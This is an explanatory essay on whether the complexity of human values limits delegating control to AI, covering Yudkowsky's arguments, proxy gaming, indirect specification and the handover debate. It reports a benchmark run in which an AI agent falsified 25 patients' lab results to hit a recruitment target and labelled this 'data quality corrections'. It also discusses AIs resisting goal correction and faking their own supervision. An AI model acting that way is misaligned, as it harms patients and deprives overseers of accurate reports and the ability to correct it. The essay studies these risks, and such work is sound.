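# Does the complexity of human values limit how much control we can delegate to AI?

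## The argument and what it is about

Complexity of value is the claim that no short description can capture what people care about, except perhaps one that relies on going back and asking them. "Values" here covers moral principles, private goods such as friendship, and the many conditions that people never state but would insist on if asked. Since the early 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited this claim as a reason for caution about handing decisions to machines. A very powerful machine that nobody could stop might produce a world that people would hate, even if its goals were almost right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gave the thesis its best-known form. It bears directly on the dispute of autumn 2026 over whether AI should take general control of society's direction.

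Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of admissions and tells it to cut waiting times. Patients with several illnesses take hours to assess, so the system refers them elsewhere, and the average wait falls by half. The managers also wanted the hospital to keep treating very sick people, but nobody wrote that down because nobody imagined it was in question. Any of them could easily have put this value into words, but there are a great many unstated values like it, and most come to mind only after something has violated them.

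People also game proxies, the simpler measures that stand in for what people really want, when no machine is involved. From 2004 England required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours, a threshold it lowered to 95% in 2010, according to VoxEU. One common trick was to keep ambulances queuing outside, since the clock started only when hospital staff took the patient on, according to the BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* Yet long waits became much rarer, and the target reduced deaths, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*. The target seems to have done good even while people gamed it, so the case against delegating to AI needs more than the observation that proxies can be gamed.

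### The premises

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human values have no short description.
2. Any specification of them (the rules, formula, examples or written guidance that tell an AI what to aim at) will therefore omit or distort something.
3. A capable system that pursues the flawed version will sacrifice what the specification omitted.
4. If people have transferred enough control to that system, they cannot undo the result.
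5. So people have a reason not to transfer that much control.

The opening premise is part empirical and part philosophical. What people care about is an empirical matter, and the list looks long. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena that includes health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty, and he doubts that the items reduce to one another. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, would reply that the other items matter only as means to pleasure, so the list of things good in themselves is much shorter. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can settle this without a worked-out account of what judgements of value are about.

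The argument moves from the claim that human values have no short description to the claim that every specification of them has gaps. This step assumes that people cannot list or measure everything that matters, which is an empirical claim about people and their instruments. Length alone would not prevent a complete specification, since biologists have written down the human genome, which is long. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday evidence for the assumption. Schools measure test scores because education is hard to measure, and governments measure GDP because welfare is hard to measure. A proxy may leave some things out, give the right things the wrong weights, or track something that merely correlates with the goal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) adds that general-purpose models pose a particular difficulty, because nobody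 can list all their uses and outputs in advance.

The next step is that a capable system sacrifices what the specification omitted. Part of this step is supported by a theorem that Neth takes from a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The theorem represents the world by *n* numbers, one for each feature that might matter, and assumes that resources are finite, so that more of one feature eventually means less of another. The proxy counts only *k* of these features, with *k* smaller than *n*, and always rises when one of them does. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a counted feature, and raise the proxy further. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally, writing that such a system will "often set the remaining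 unconstrained variables to extreme values".

The theorem does not determine whether people end up worse off. Neth's example has two goods, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The world's value is *x* + *y*, and resources limit it to combinations where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. A system told to maximise happiness alone drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so the world's value is also 4.25. That is worse than doing nothing if the world started with 3 of each, for a value of 6, but better if it started with 2 of each, for a value of 4.

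So it matters how much of the omitted good the world already contains. Neth's condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance, is that the present world has some of an omitted good and that losing all of it would outweigh any gain elsewhere. That seems plausible for a hospital that currently treats its hard cases well, but it is a judgement about value that mathematics can't settle. The theorem also assumes that the AI maximises some function, which is controversial among philosophers, and it describes the end point of optimisation but not how quickly an AI approaches it. The word "capable" therefore matters in the premise. English hospital managers had limited power to optimise for their target, and they had consciences and colleagues to restrain them.

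The premise about irreversibility is empirical, and it is false for most of what people now delegate. In the hospital case, the board would read the complaints and cancel the contract. The harm to some patients could not be undone, but the hospital would return to its old practice. Neth considers a general remedy of this kind, in which people let the system pursue its proxy, watch whether things get worse, and stop it if they do. This works as long as people can detect the decline and the system doesn't prevent them from switching it off. Both conditions are easier to meet when the system handles hospital admissions than when it runs a government.

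The argument therefore gives a reason against delegating control to AI, and the strength of that reason depends on how much control we delegate. Weighing it against other reasons, including whatever is wrong with leaving the same decisions to people, is a moral and political task.

### What "no short description" means

The measure behind the opening premise is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing and then stops. The blog essay *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) traces the theory to work by Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin in the 1960s. Take a string of a million digits that goes 010101 and so on. It is long to print but has a tiny description, since a one-line program can write "01" half a million times. Now take a record of a million coin tosses.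 Almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it, because there is no pattern to exploit. (The choice of programming language shifts these lengths only by a fixed amount.)

According to the complexity of value thesis, what people care about is more like the coin tosses than the repeating digits. The claim is only that a great deal of separate information remains after someone has found all the patterns. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmer corrects it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another correction, a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones, such as that the friends in a good life should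 be real.

Nobody has proved that human values have no short description. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given string, so support for the thesis comes from the repeated failure of proposed formulas, and a single successful one would refute it. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no central demonstration and offers a counting argument instead. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings cannot have a short program. He puts the share of 1,000-byte strings that shrink to 990 bytes at under one in 1,024, and a direct count gives a far smaller share, under one in 10^24. But this argument is about strings drawn at random, and human values were produced by evolution and culture, which can leave plenty of regularity behind. The count therefore does little more than put the burden of proof on anyone with a one-line theory of the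 good.

Yudkowsky also limits the thesis to an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it, "without further looking at humans". Without this condition, short descriptions of human values are easy to find. One is "whatever these people would want on reflection", though it specifies only where to look for the values, which would still have to be found. This kind of specification is called indirect, and having an AI infer values from behaviour, judgements or writing is called value learning. Both approaches get around the second premise without having to deny the first.

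### Complexity, fragility and motivation

People often use "complexity" to cover two further claims, and the argument depends on each as a separate claim. The first, fragility of value, is the claim that leaving out or distorting one part of human values can destroy most of the value of the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of a good life with 50 bytes missing. The result might be worth nothing, rather than 95% of the full value, because the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it.

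The argument is alarming mostly because it claims that human values are fragile, meaning that getting them slightly wrong would ruin the outcome. Complexity does not imply fragility. A photograph takes a long description yet survives the loss of a twentieth of its pixels quite well, whereas one wrong digit makes a four-digit PIN useless. If human values resemble the photograph, the first two premises could both be true and a slightly wrong AI would still produce only a slightly worse world.

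An AI that has the right description must also be motivated to act on it, and the length of the description can't show whether it is. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) placed AI agents in 40 simulated jobs, nearly half of them in healthcare and clinical trials, and gave each agent a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. In a case similar to the hospital example, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in its database qualified. The model in that run, MiniMax-M2.7, overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and reported "data quality corrections". It did this even though its written instructions stated the relevant value, telling it to recruit only patients who genuinely met the medical criteria.

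Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% to 62.8%. When asked in a separate session to judge their own records, the eleven models with violations each judged between 61% and 96% of them to be unethical. Judging a finished record is easier than noticing a problem during a task, so these figures do not prove that the models identified the violations as unethical while committing them. The scenarios also contained deliberate loopholes, so they are a stress test and a poor guide to how often violations happen in ordinary use. Even so, a longer or better specification would not obviously have helped the 25 patients.

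### How much control

Delegation means letting an AI system make decisions that a person or institution would otherwise make, within some scope and with some power to take them back. The argument's conclusion depends on how much control is transferred, so we need to distinguish between kinds of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sorts delegated tasks by more than a dozen characteristics. Three dimensions matter most here.

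Scope is the range of decisions the system makes and how much depends on them. When the scope is narrow, a person sets the goal and the system carries it out. When it is widest, the system sets its own objectives, which *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) treats as the highest of three levels of autonomy. Reversibility is whether people can undo what the system did. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. The remaining dimension is whether anyone can check the result. A computer can verify a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it, but open-ended research requires either expensive expert review or a lot of trust.

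More often than one might expect, people can check a decision but not reverse it, or the other way around. A bank can see exactly which bad trade its software made and still not get the money back. A legislature can repeal a policy in an afternoon, but it may never learn that the policy should be repealed.

| Case | Scope | Can people reverse it? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | One traveller's trip | Mostly, apart from non-refundable tickets | Yes, by reading the itinerary |
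| AI running a company's research | What one firm studies and builds | At first; less once later work rests on it | In part; a poor choice of direction shows late |
| AI judge | One dispute at a time, binding on the parties | On appeal, though not for years already served in prison | In part; other judges can reread the ruling, but there is no answer key |
| AI governing a society | Nearly everything, including the rules for its own removal | Only if the system permits it | Hardly, if it also runs the courts and the statistics office |

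The booking agent may well get an unstated value wrong, say by choosing a 5 a.m. departure to save four pounds, but the traveller finds out and changes the ticket. A court system would probably run the same AI judge in every courtroom, so one omission would be repeated in thousands of rulings, even though the judge's role looks narrow. In the research case, the risk depends on what the company makes. If it makes medicines, regulators and clinical trials check the AI's choices before they affect the public, but if it builds AI, the system may be shaping its own successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses an arrangement in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable successors and also make the strategic decisions. A mistaken value there could pass into each later system, and the people meant to catch it would be relying on those systems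 for advice.

Only the governing AI is a case of handover, the delegation of general control over society's direction, usually meant to be lasting. The premise about irreversibility is most plausible for that case and fails almost completely for the booking agent. The judge and the research director fall in between, and how well the premise holds for them depends a good deal on details such as who hears the appeals.

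People who accept much of this still disagree about what to do. Some would not transfer general control at all. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the hopeful versions leave little room for self-determination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad as handing over control, except not building superintelligent AI. Others would delegate only what people can check and reverse. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would let AIs work out what is valuable and then trust them with most high-stakes decisions, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Some reply that human control has the same defect, since presidents and boards also rely on crude measures and leave out things that other people care about.

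## 2001–2012: The claim that values are too complex to write down

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about machines with the wrong purpose decades before anyone tied the problem to the complexity of values. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described draughts-playing machines that learned from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He expected learning machines to take on more important jobs. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner, who might not find out about the unsaleable stock until six months after he should have stopped production. If the rules for winning a war game did not match what the country wanted, a machine trained on that game might pursue a win on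 points even at the cost of losing the country.

Wiener's warning applies when people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it. In that case, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was thinking mostly of speed, since an operator with a working off switch may still learn too late that he should have used it. Wiener compared him to a patient whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he gets no signals from his limbs. By the same reasoning, a hospital board that can cancel its AI contract at any time still depends on the complaints reaching it.

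None of this requires human purposes to be complicated. The bottle manufacturer presumably wanted to make a profit, which is easy to state, but he gave the machine a different instruction. Wiener came closer to the later argument in 1964, in a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints. He considered conflicts in which people must ask again in every situation who is a friend and who is an enemy, yet must put the right questions to an "inexorable machine" in advance.

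### Rules, examples and smiling faces

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected programmers to get some of the AI's goals wrong. He thought this a small risk as long as the AI wanted to find and fix their mistakes, a view that may surprise readers of his later work. He had no interest in "endless lists of proscriptions".

Yudkowsky's example is an AI told to love its mother and father, which responds by planning to turn the universe into copies of them. An AI that is certain of its goals will resist the programmers' attempts to correct it. If it has three goals and the programmers delete one, its future self will pursue only the other two, which is a loss by its present standards. An AI that treats its goals as guesses about what the programmers meant can take the correction as evidence. Even then, the correction may come too late. One version of the AI in the story accepts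 it only after transforming the Midwest, while the version that works asks before acting.

Yudkowsky's dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, showed why teaching an AI values by example might fail as badly as writing rules for it. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than any living human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures.

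Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, an email that quotes Hibbard's objections, answered that the mistake looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. While the machine is weak it cannot make molecular faces, so nobody ever gets to label one as "not a smile". By the time it can make them, it is too powerful to correct. (He also mentioned that he no longer held to the ideas in his own 2001 book.)

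Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* supported this claim by counting the possible ways to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled photographs is compatible with an enormous number of these sortings. A machine chooses among them according to its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way rather than another, and the sorting it chooses is not guaranteed to be the one the user intended. Yudkowsky also retold a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, though he admitted that he had never found an original source for it. The counting argument does not depend on the story, but it shows only that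 a wrong generalisation is possible, not how likely one is.

Hibbard had a better case than Yudkowsky allowed. If Hibbard's recogniser worked as well as he promised, it would exclude molecular faces, and Yudkowsky's objection would lose its most memorable example. But as Yudkowsky also argued, even a machine with a flawless concept of a human smile could satisfy its goal by fixing people's faces into permanent smiles, because smiling is only a proxy for being happy. Hibbard's 2004 revision addressed this worry by having the machine keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a powerful machine could manufacture things that count as people agreeing. That seems too quick, because a machine that can fake its own supervision has escaped control, which would be a disaster whether human values were complex or simple.

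### The wish machine

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the best-known statement of the problem, does not involve AI. It describes an "Outcome Pump", a device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user gives each possible outcome a reset probability. The final probability of an outcome is then proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that no reset follows. If the user sets a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds for a fair coin shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

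Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that makes the outcomes you specify more likely. It doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and tell it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck, because each rule excludes only one of the bad ways to move her away from the centre.

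If you wish for a woman to be rescued from a burning house, you want her alive, unhurt, and preferably not terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would you accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue? Does it matter if she has only eighteen months to live? People have answers to many such questions but have never written them down. A human rescuer shares most of the answers, so nobody would think to tell a firefighter not to blow up the house. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

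Readers of the essay have pointed out that this result depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. If a rescue normally has a one in ten chance, and an explosion that throws her clear has a one in a million chance, the explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the pump's settings favour it by more than 100,000 to 1. A cruder instruction, which accepted any outcome where she is outside within twenty minutes, would usually lead to a firefighter carrying her out. So the disaster has two causes, the values that the user left out and the extreme weight given to distance. Only the first is evidence about the complexity of values, because the second is part of a separate premise, that a capable system sacrifices whatever its instructions leave out.

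### Why values would have so many parts

Someone might accept the story and still think that all these concerns come down to one thing, such as happiness. Yudkowsky tests this idea on Frankena's list of goods by asking what a very powerful happiness-maximiser would do about freedom. A weak one, able only to nudge society, would probably give people somewhat more freedom, since that tends to make them happier. A powerful one could produce more happiness by creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Freedom is a useful means to happiness only while the maximiser's options are limited. The same test can be applied to friendship or knowledge, and it should trouble anyone who assumed that the goods on the list would always occur together. It isn't an argument against a hedonist who would accept the brains as a good outcome.

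Evolution offers a reason to expect a long list of human values. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. They evolved separate likings and aversions, including desires for food, status, children, company and new things, because each had helped often enough. They did not evolve a conscious goal of reproducing from which they could work out the rest. People now want these things for their own sake, even when they do nothing for reproduction. Yudkowsky had already called the human goal system a "godawful mess" in 2001, with every piece there because it was useful at some point in our history. This explains well why human motives are many and untidy, but it leaves open whether people would stand by all of them, and critics later based an objection on that question.

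Factual reasoning, in contrast, seems to have a simple core. In principle, a reasoner needs little more than a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Yudkowsky notes that evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding poisonous snakes, and that the ability they acquired was later enough to discover general relativity. He doesn't expect values to generalize this way. An AI that behaves well on familiar problems may go wrong on a new one that depends on a value the others never involved. He adds that if an AI does seem to produce correct moral answers with no apparent source, its makers should suspect that it has learned to say whatever earns their trust.

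But what people value is a fact about people, so a machine with the simple core of factual reasoning ought to be able to learn it as it learns about snakes and planets. Yudkowsky agrees, and in 2024 he added a note to the wish essay denying that he had ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. His claim is about how much information it takes to specify the machine's goals. The contrast with factual reasoning therefore gives no reason to doubt that a machine could learn our values, though it does suggest that intelligence alone won't make a machine pursue them.

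### Does length make values hard to specify?

People have recorded the human genome, so length alone does not stop them from writing something down. The description in Yudkowsky's illustration is a thousand bytes, or 8,000 bits. If someone could choose yes-or-no questions so that each answer halved the remaining possibilities, 8,000 answers would determine the whole description, and giving them would take a few weeks.

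The difficulty is knowing which questions to ask, and Yudkowsky worries that the examples people supply may not cover some of the distinctions that matter. If they leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, 2^400 different descriptions fit all the examples. Some of the missing answers may not exist yet. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube was the subject of a long court battle. A machine could not learn from any collection of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether removing her life support was murder, since nobody there was ever in her condition or had to decide what to think about it.

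A long description is hard to write by hand but may still be fairly easy to learn. Yudkowsky compared specifying worthwhile happiness by hand to hand-coding a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he called impossible. As far as anyone knows, he was right about hand-coding, but software now recognises cats very well because engineers trained networks on labelled photographs instead. Values could prove harder than cats, because an AI with mistaken values could spread its mistakes across the world in a way a cat detector can't, and because people agree less about values. But these are concerns about power and disagreement, and they would apply even if values had a short description.

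### The future that lacks only boredom

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even a nearly complete description of human values might not be good enough. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

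Yudkowsky uses the trade-off between exploring and exploiting to argue that an intelligent mind need not get bored. Someone choosing restaurants does well to try new ones at first, because a good discovery improves every later dinner. Once another trial is likely to lose more than it gains, a person who cares only about good dinners will keep going back to the best place found so far. Human boredom is different because it demands novelty for its own sake. Critics have replied that exploration stays useful wherever the world keeps changing or rivals keep improving, so competing minds would go on seeking new things. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to a mind that has no rivals and nothing useful left to learn, so the boredom argument is about a single system in charge of everything.

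The boredom example is weaker evidence of fragility than it first appears. Yudkowsky says he is not giving the full argument, which he thinks would take him back through three quarters of his earlier posts. The example also assumes that everything except boredom survives, and it's hard to see how that could be so. Frankena's list includes knowledge, achievement, self-expression and friendship, and endlessly repeating one experience would frustrate nearly all of them. A mind that kept those values would have many reasons to do something new even if it never got bored. If values overlap like this, losing one may do limited damage, because the others would still motivate much of the same behavior.

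Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a more recent treatment of related claims, offers a way to measure how bad the repetitive future would be. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the best future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. To call endless repeated bliss nearly worthless, say 1% as good as the best future, you would have to be willing to trade it for a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction. Many people would surely refuse. The unconscious future is a much more convincing example of a nearly worthless one, since it is hard to say for whom it would be good. So it seems fair to grant that leaving out at least one value would be ruinous. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, which remains unproven.

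The boredom case illustrates complexity rather well, because a short rule against repetition would need a list of exceptions to repair the omission. Breathing and reasoning from evidence are both repetitive, and *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) treats both as things that a mind may sensibly exempt from boredom.

### The Golem Genie

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses the genie to test moral theories. A "Golem Genie" announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. The genie has unlimited power and takes instructions literally, with no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm think a self-improving AI might resemble it in both respects,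 and they test several theories this way. The last column gives replies that a defender of each theory could make.

| What the machine is told to do | What it might do | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill space with tiny digital minds, each looping one very pleasant experience | Accept this as good, or require the pleasures to be varied and real |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly | Count what death takes from people as well |
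| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that lying on the ground satisfies them completely | Count only the desires they have now, or would have on reflection |
| Obey fixed rules | Delete the rules, or build other machines without them | Make the rules part of its goals, and define "harm" and "human" |
| Learn principles from past cases | Pick up a coincidental pattern in the cases | Keep supplying new cases and corrections |

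Every defender here except the hedonist, who accepts the outcome, ends up adding to the description of what people want or sending the machine back to people for more information, which gives some support to the claim that values are complex. Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they can't show that every theory would fail, and they leave Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and many others for readers to try. They also rely on the tank story to reject learning from cases, which is thin evidence. The test is also very severe, and most of the horror comes from stipulating that the outcome can't be reversed. A theory could fail this test and still guide people well, because people apply theories with common sense and can change their minds.

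They then look to psychology for evidence that doesn't depend on genies. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, men looked at two photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Very few noticed the switch. The rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some who had picked a solemn-looking woman said, "I like her smile." Another study involved a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" to only his right hemisphere, he got up and walked. They asked him why, and his left hemisphere produced the answer that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

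These findings seriously weaken the idea that people can write their values down, since a person who invents reasons for a choice made seconds ago will not give a reliable account of the good life. They are much weaker evidence that values are complex, because a simple value could be just as hidden as a complicated one. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had drawn a more radical conclusion in 1984, in a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote. He thought people were wrong to assume that they have well-defined wishes and merely struggle to express them. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," he wrote, and he warned that people who delegate may not discover that their servants have misinterpreted them until it is too late to turn back.

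### Might people settle on something simple?

Muehlhauser and Helm concede that if people knew more and had time to resolve their contradictions, their values "might be simpler and easier to specify" than they are now. This could undo the argument that values are too complex to write down. Someone able to choose her own desires might drop the craving for ice cream that evolution gave her. The brain also seems to have more than one system for assigning value, one based on habit and another on planning, and people might on reflection prefer the values assigned by the planning system. They could then want to be rid of much of the complexity that evolution left in their values.

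Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected in an online discussion in July 2011 that people's values aren't necessarily complex just because they don't know of a simple goal to give a world-controlling AI. Everyone in the discussion could agree that they knew of no such goal yet, but Dai thought he might choose a simple one after more time to think. A rich and varied future also need not come from complex values, a distinction made in the title of *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. Natural selection, for example, produced both orchids and whales through the single criterion of reproductive success.

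Another participant answered with a version of Yudkowsky's counting argument, adding that brains hold so much accidental detail that a simple human goal would be a remarkable coincidence. Dai asked why all that detail should count as part of our values. A person with Tourette's syndrome does not value the urge to swear, and a gambler may wish he were less easily addicted. Dai seems to have the better argument, because the detail in our brains supports the thesis only if we would endorse much of that detail, and nobody has shown how much we would.

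A more practical answer concedes that a simple answer may exist but denies that this matters much. If nobody yet knows the simple answer, people can only give a machine their present confused state of knowledge, which is complex. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article similarly considers whether what we want is so simple, and we are so sure of it, that we would commit ourselves irrevocably to one statement of it in the near future. We are plainly not in that position, and the commenter thinks we would not be even if everyone felt certain that they wanted only as many diamonds as possible. The case against a permanent commitment therefore doesn't depend on values being complex, as long as people remain unsure what they want. Dai's point still affects what to do next, because if a simple answer exists, a few decades of philosophy might find it.

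Uncertainty about the ultimate good would matter less if people could specify ordinary tasks without resolving it. Dai suggested that a machine asked for a cheeseburger might need no detailed knowledge of humans. Its goal could penalise anything consequential that crossed a boundary around the machine, except the cheeseburger. This looks promising for that task, but someone still has to specify which effects are consequential, and the approach would be useless for a machine whose job is to change the world outside the boundary. A reply to the comment on Yudkowsky's article argues that the same issue depends on whether a machine can paint all the cars pink without going on to cover galaxies with pink cars. If people can safely specify limited jobs like that, they can delegate a great deal before settling what a good future is.

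### What the thesis excludes

For Yudkowsky, the thesis is true if and only if, among workable and acceptable ways of building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to state the AI's own goals briefly and have it achieve enough of the available value. A short program might in principle rerun evolution billions of times until it found a species like ours, but it does not count because it would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard countless thinking beings. "Reliably knowable" weakens the thesis considerably, because a simple formula that people might discover in a century would not refute it. This version of the thesis is compatible with most of what Dai said.

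The claim rules out short lists of goals that programmers fix in advance, such as "maximise happiness" with a hand-written rule for detecting happiness. It still allows value learning, machines that ask people when they are unsure, and indirect specifications such as Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he called the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and recommended detailed learning from human values as the starting point.

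The thesis allows people to hand control to an AI, provided it has really inherited their values. *Value is Fragile* concludes that a good future needs a "goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals". That system could be a machine, so the essay's warning, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes", does not rule out every handover. Yudkowsky acknowledged, however, that people lacked a simple rule for deriving what human beings value from observations of them.

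## 2004–2019: Letting the machine find out what people value

From 2004, the main reply to the argument from complexity was that programmers do not have to write down human values if a machine can learn them. Programmers must then specify how the machine should learn these values, which helps only if that is easier to get right than a list of the values themselves.

### What people would want on reflection

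In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrong and asks for box A. A friend who knows where the diamond is and still hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should model people's minds, work out what they would want under better conditions, and act on the result.

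Under those conditions people know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They also think faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought. People are also closer to who they wish they were. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the AI should leave the murder out of his volition. Finally, people have "grown up farther together". This condition is included because moral views develop through company and argument, which a model of each person thinking alone in a padded cell would leave out.

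The AI would do this for everyone alive and act where the results agree, which is what "coherent" means here. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI should leave options open where the answer depends on choices that humanity hasn't made yet. People's considered wishes also decide which of their desires count, and can replace the whole procedure. Yudkowsky therefore calls it an "initial dynamic", a way of asking people what they want built, which might be a constitution or no AI at all.

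Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep track of how far it could trust its own predictions. It would measure "spread" (how unpredictable a person's volition is), "muddle" (how far it contradicts itself) and "distance" (how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now). If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI should stop and call a programmer. He also suggested that people's distant future selves should be able to forbid things more easily than demand them. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

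To illustrate the complexity of human values, Yudkowsky imagines human psychology as 245 separate drives, and a programmer who writes ten commandments that roughly capture the first ten. The AI would then ignore the other 235. An AI that started from people's actual minds could find all 245. It could also correct some of its makers' mistakes, because "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

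The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for indirect specification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that moral philosophers disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong, and that earlier generations were confident of moral views that now look terrible. Today's best theory probably contains serious errors too, and building it into a machine's goals would preserve them. A superintelligence would be better placed to find those errors, so Bostrom recommended leaving as much of the thinking to it as possible. This argument doesn't depend on values being complex. If Wei Dai was right that people might settle on something simple after long reflection, a machine that extrapolates their reflection should arrive at the same answer.

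### Reflection has to start somewhere

The outcome may depend on how the programmers set up the reflection. They must decide what counts as knowing more, in what order people learn things, whom they talk to, and who takes part. Someone who reads the case against eating meat and then spends a year among farmers may disagree with someone who did the two in the opposite order, even though both know the same facts.

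Yudkowsky concedes most of this. Different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, or to the same one. If there are several, he is content with any that people would find a nice place to live, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that every endpoint would meet that condition.

Yudkowsky's own example of infants shows how much the starting point can affect the result. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated each person's volition separately might turn babies into something very strange. An AI that started from humanity's combined volition would let the majority decide what infants should grow into. Yudkowsky preferred the combined version, partly because it could later hand decisions back to individuals, whereas a system of separate volitions could never rewrite its own ground rules.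 That is a sensible reason, but as he writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the programmers would have to choose the combined version themselves before consulting anyone's volition.

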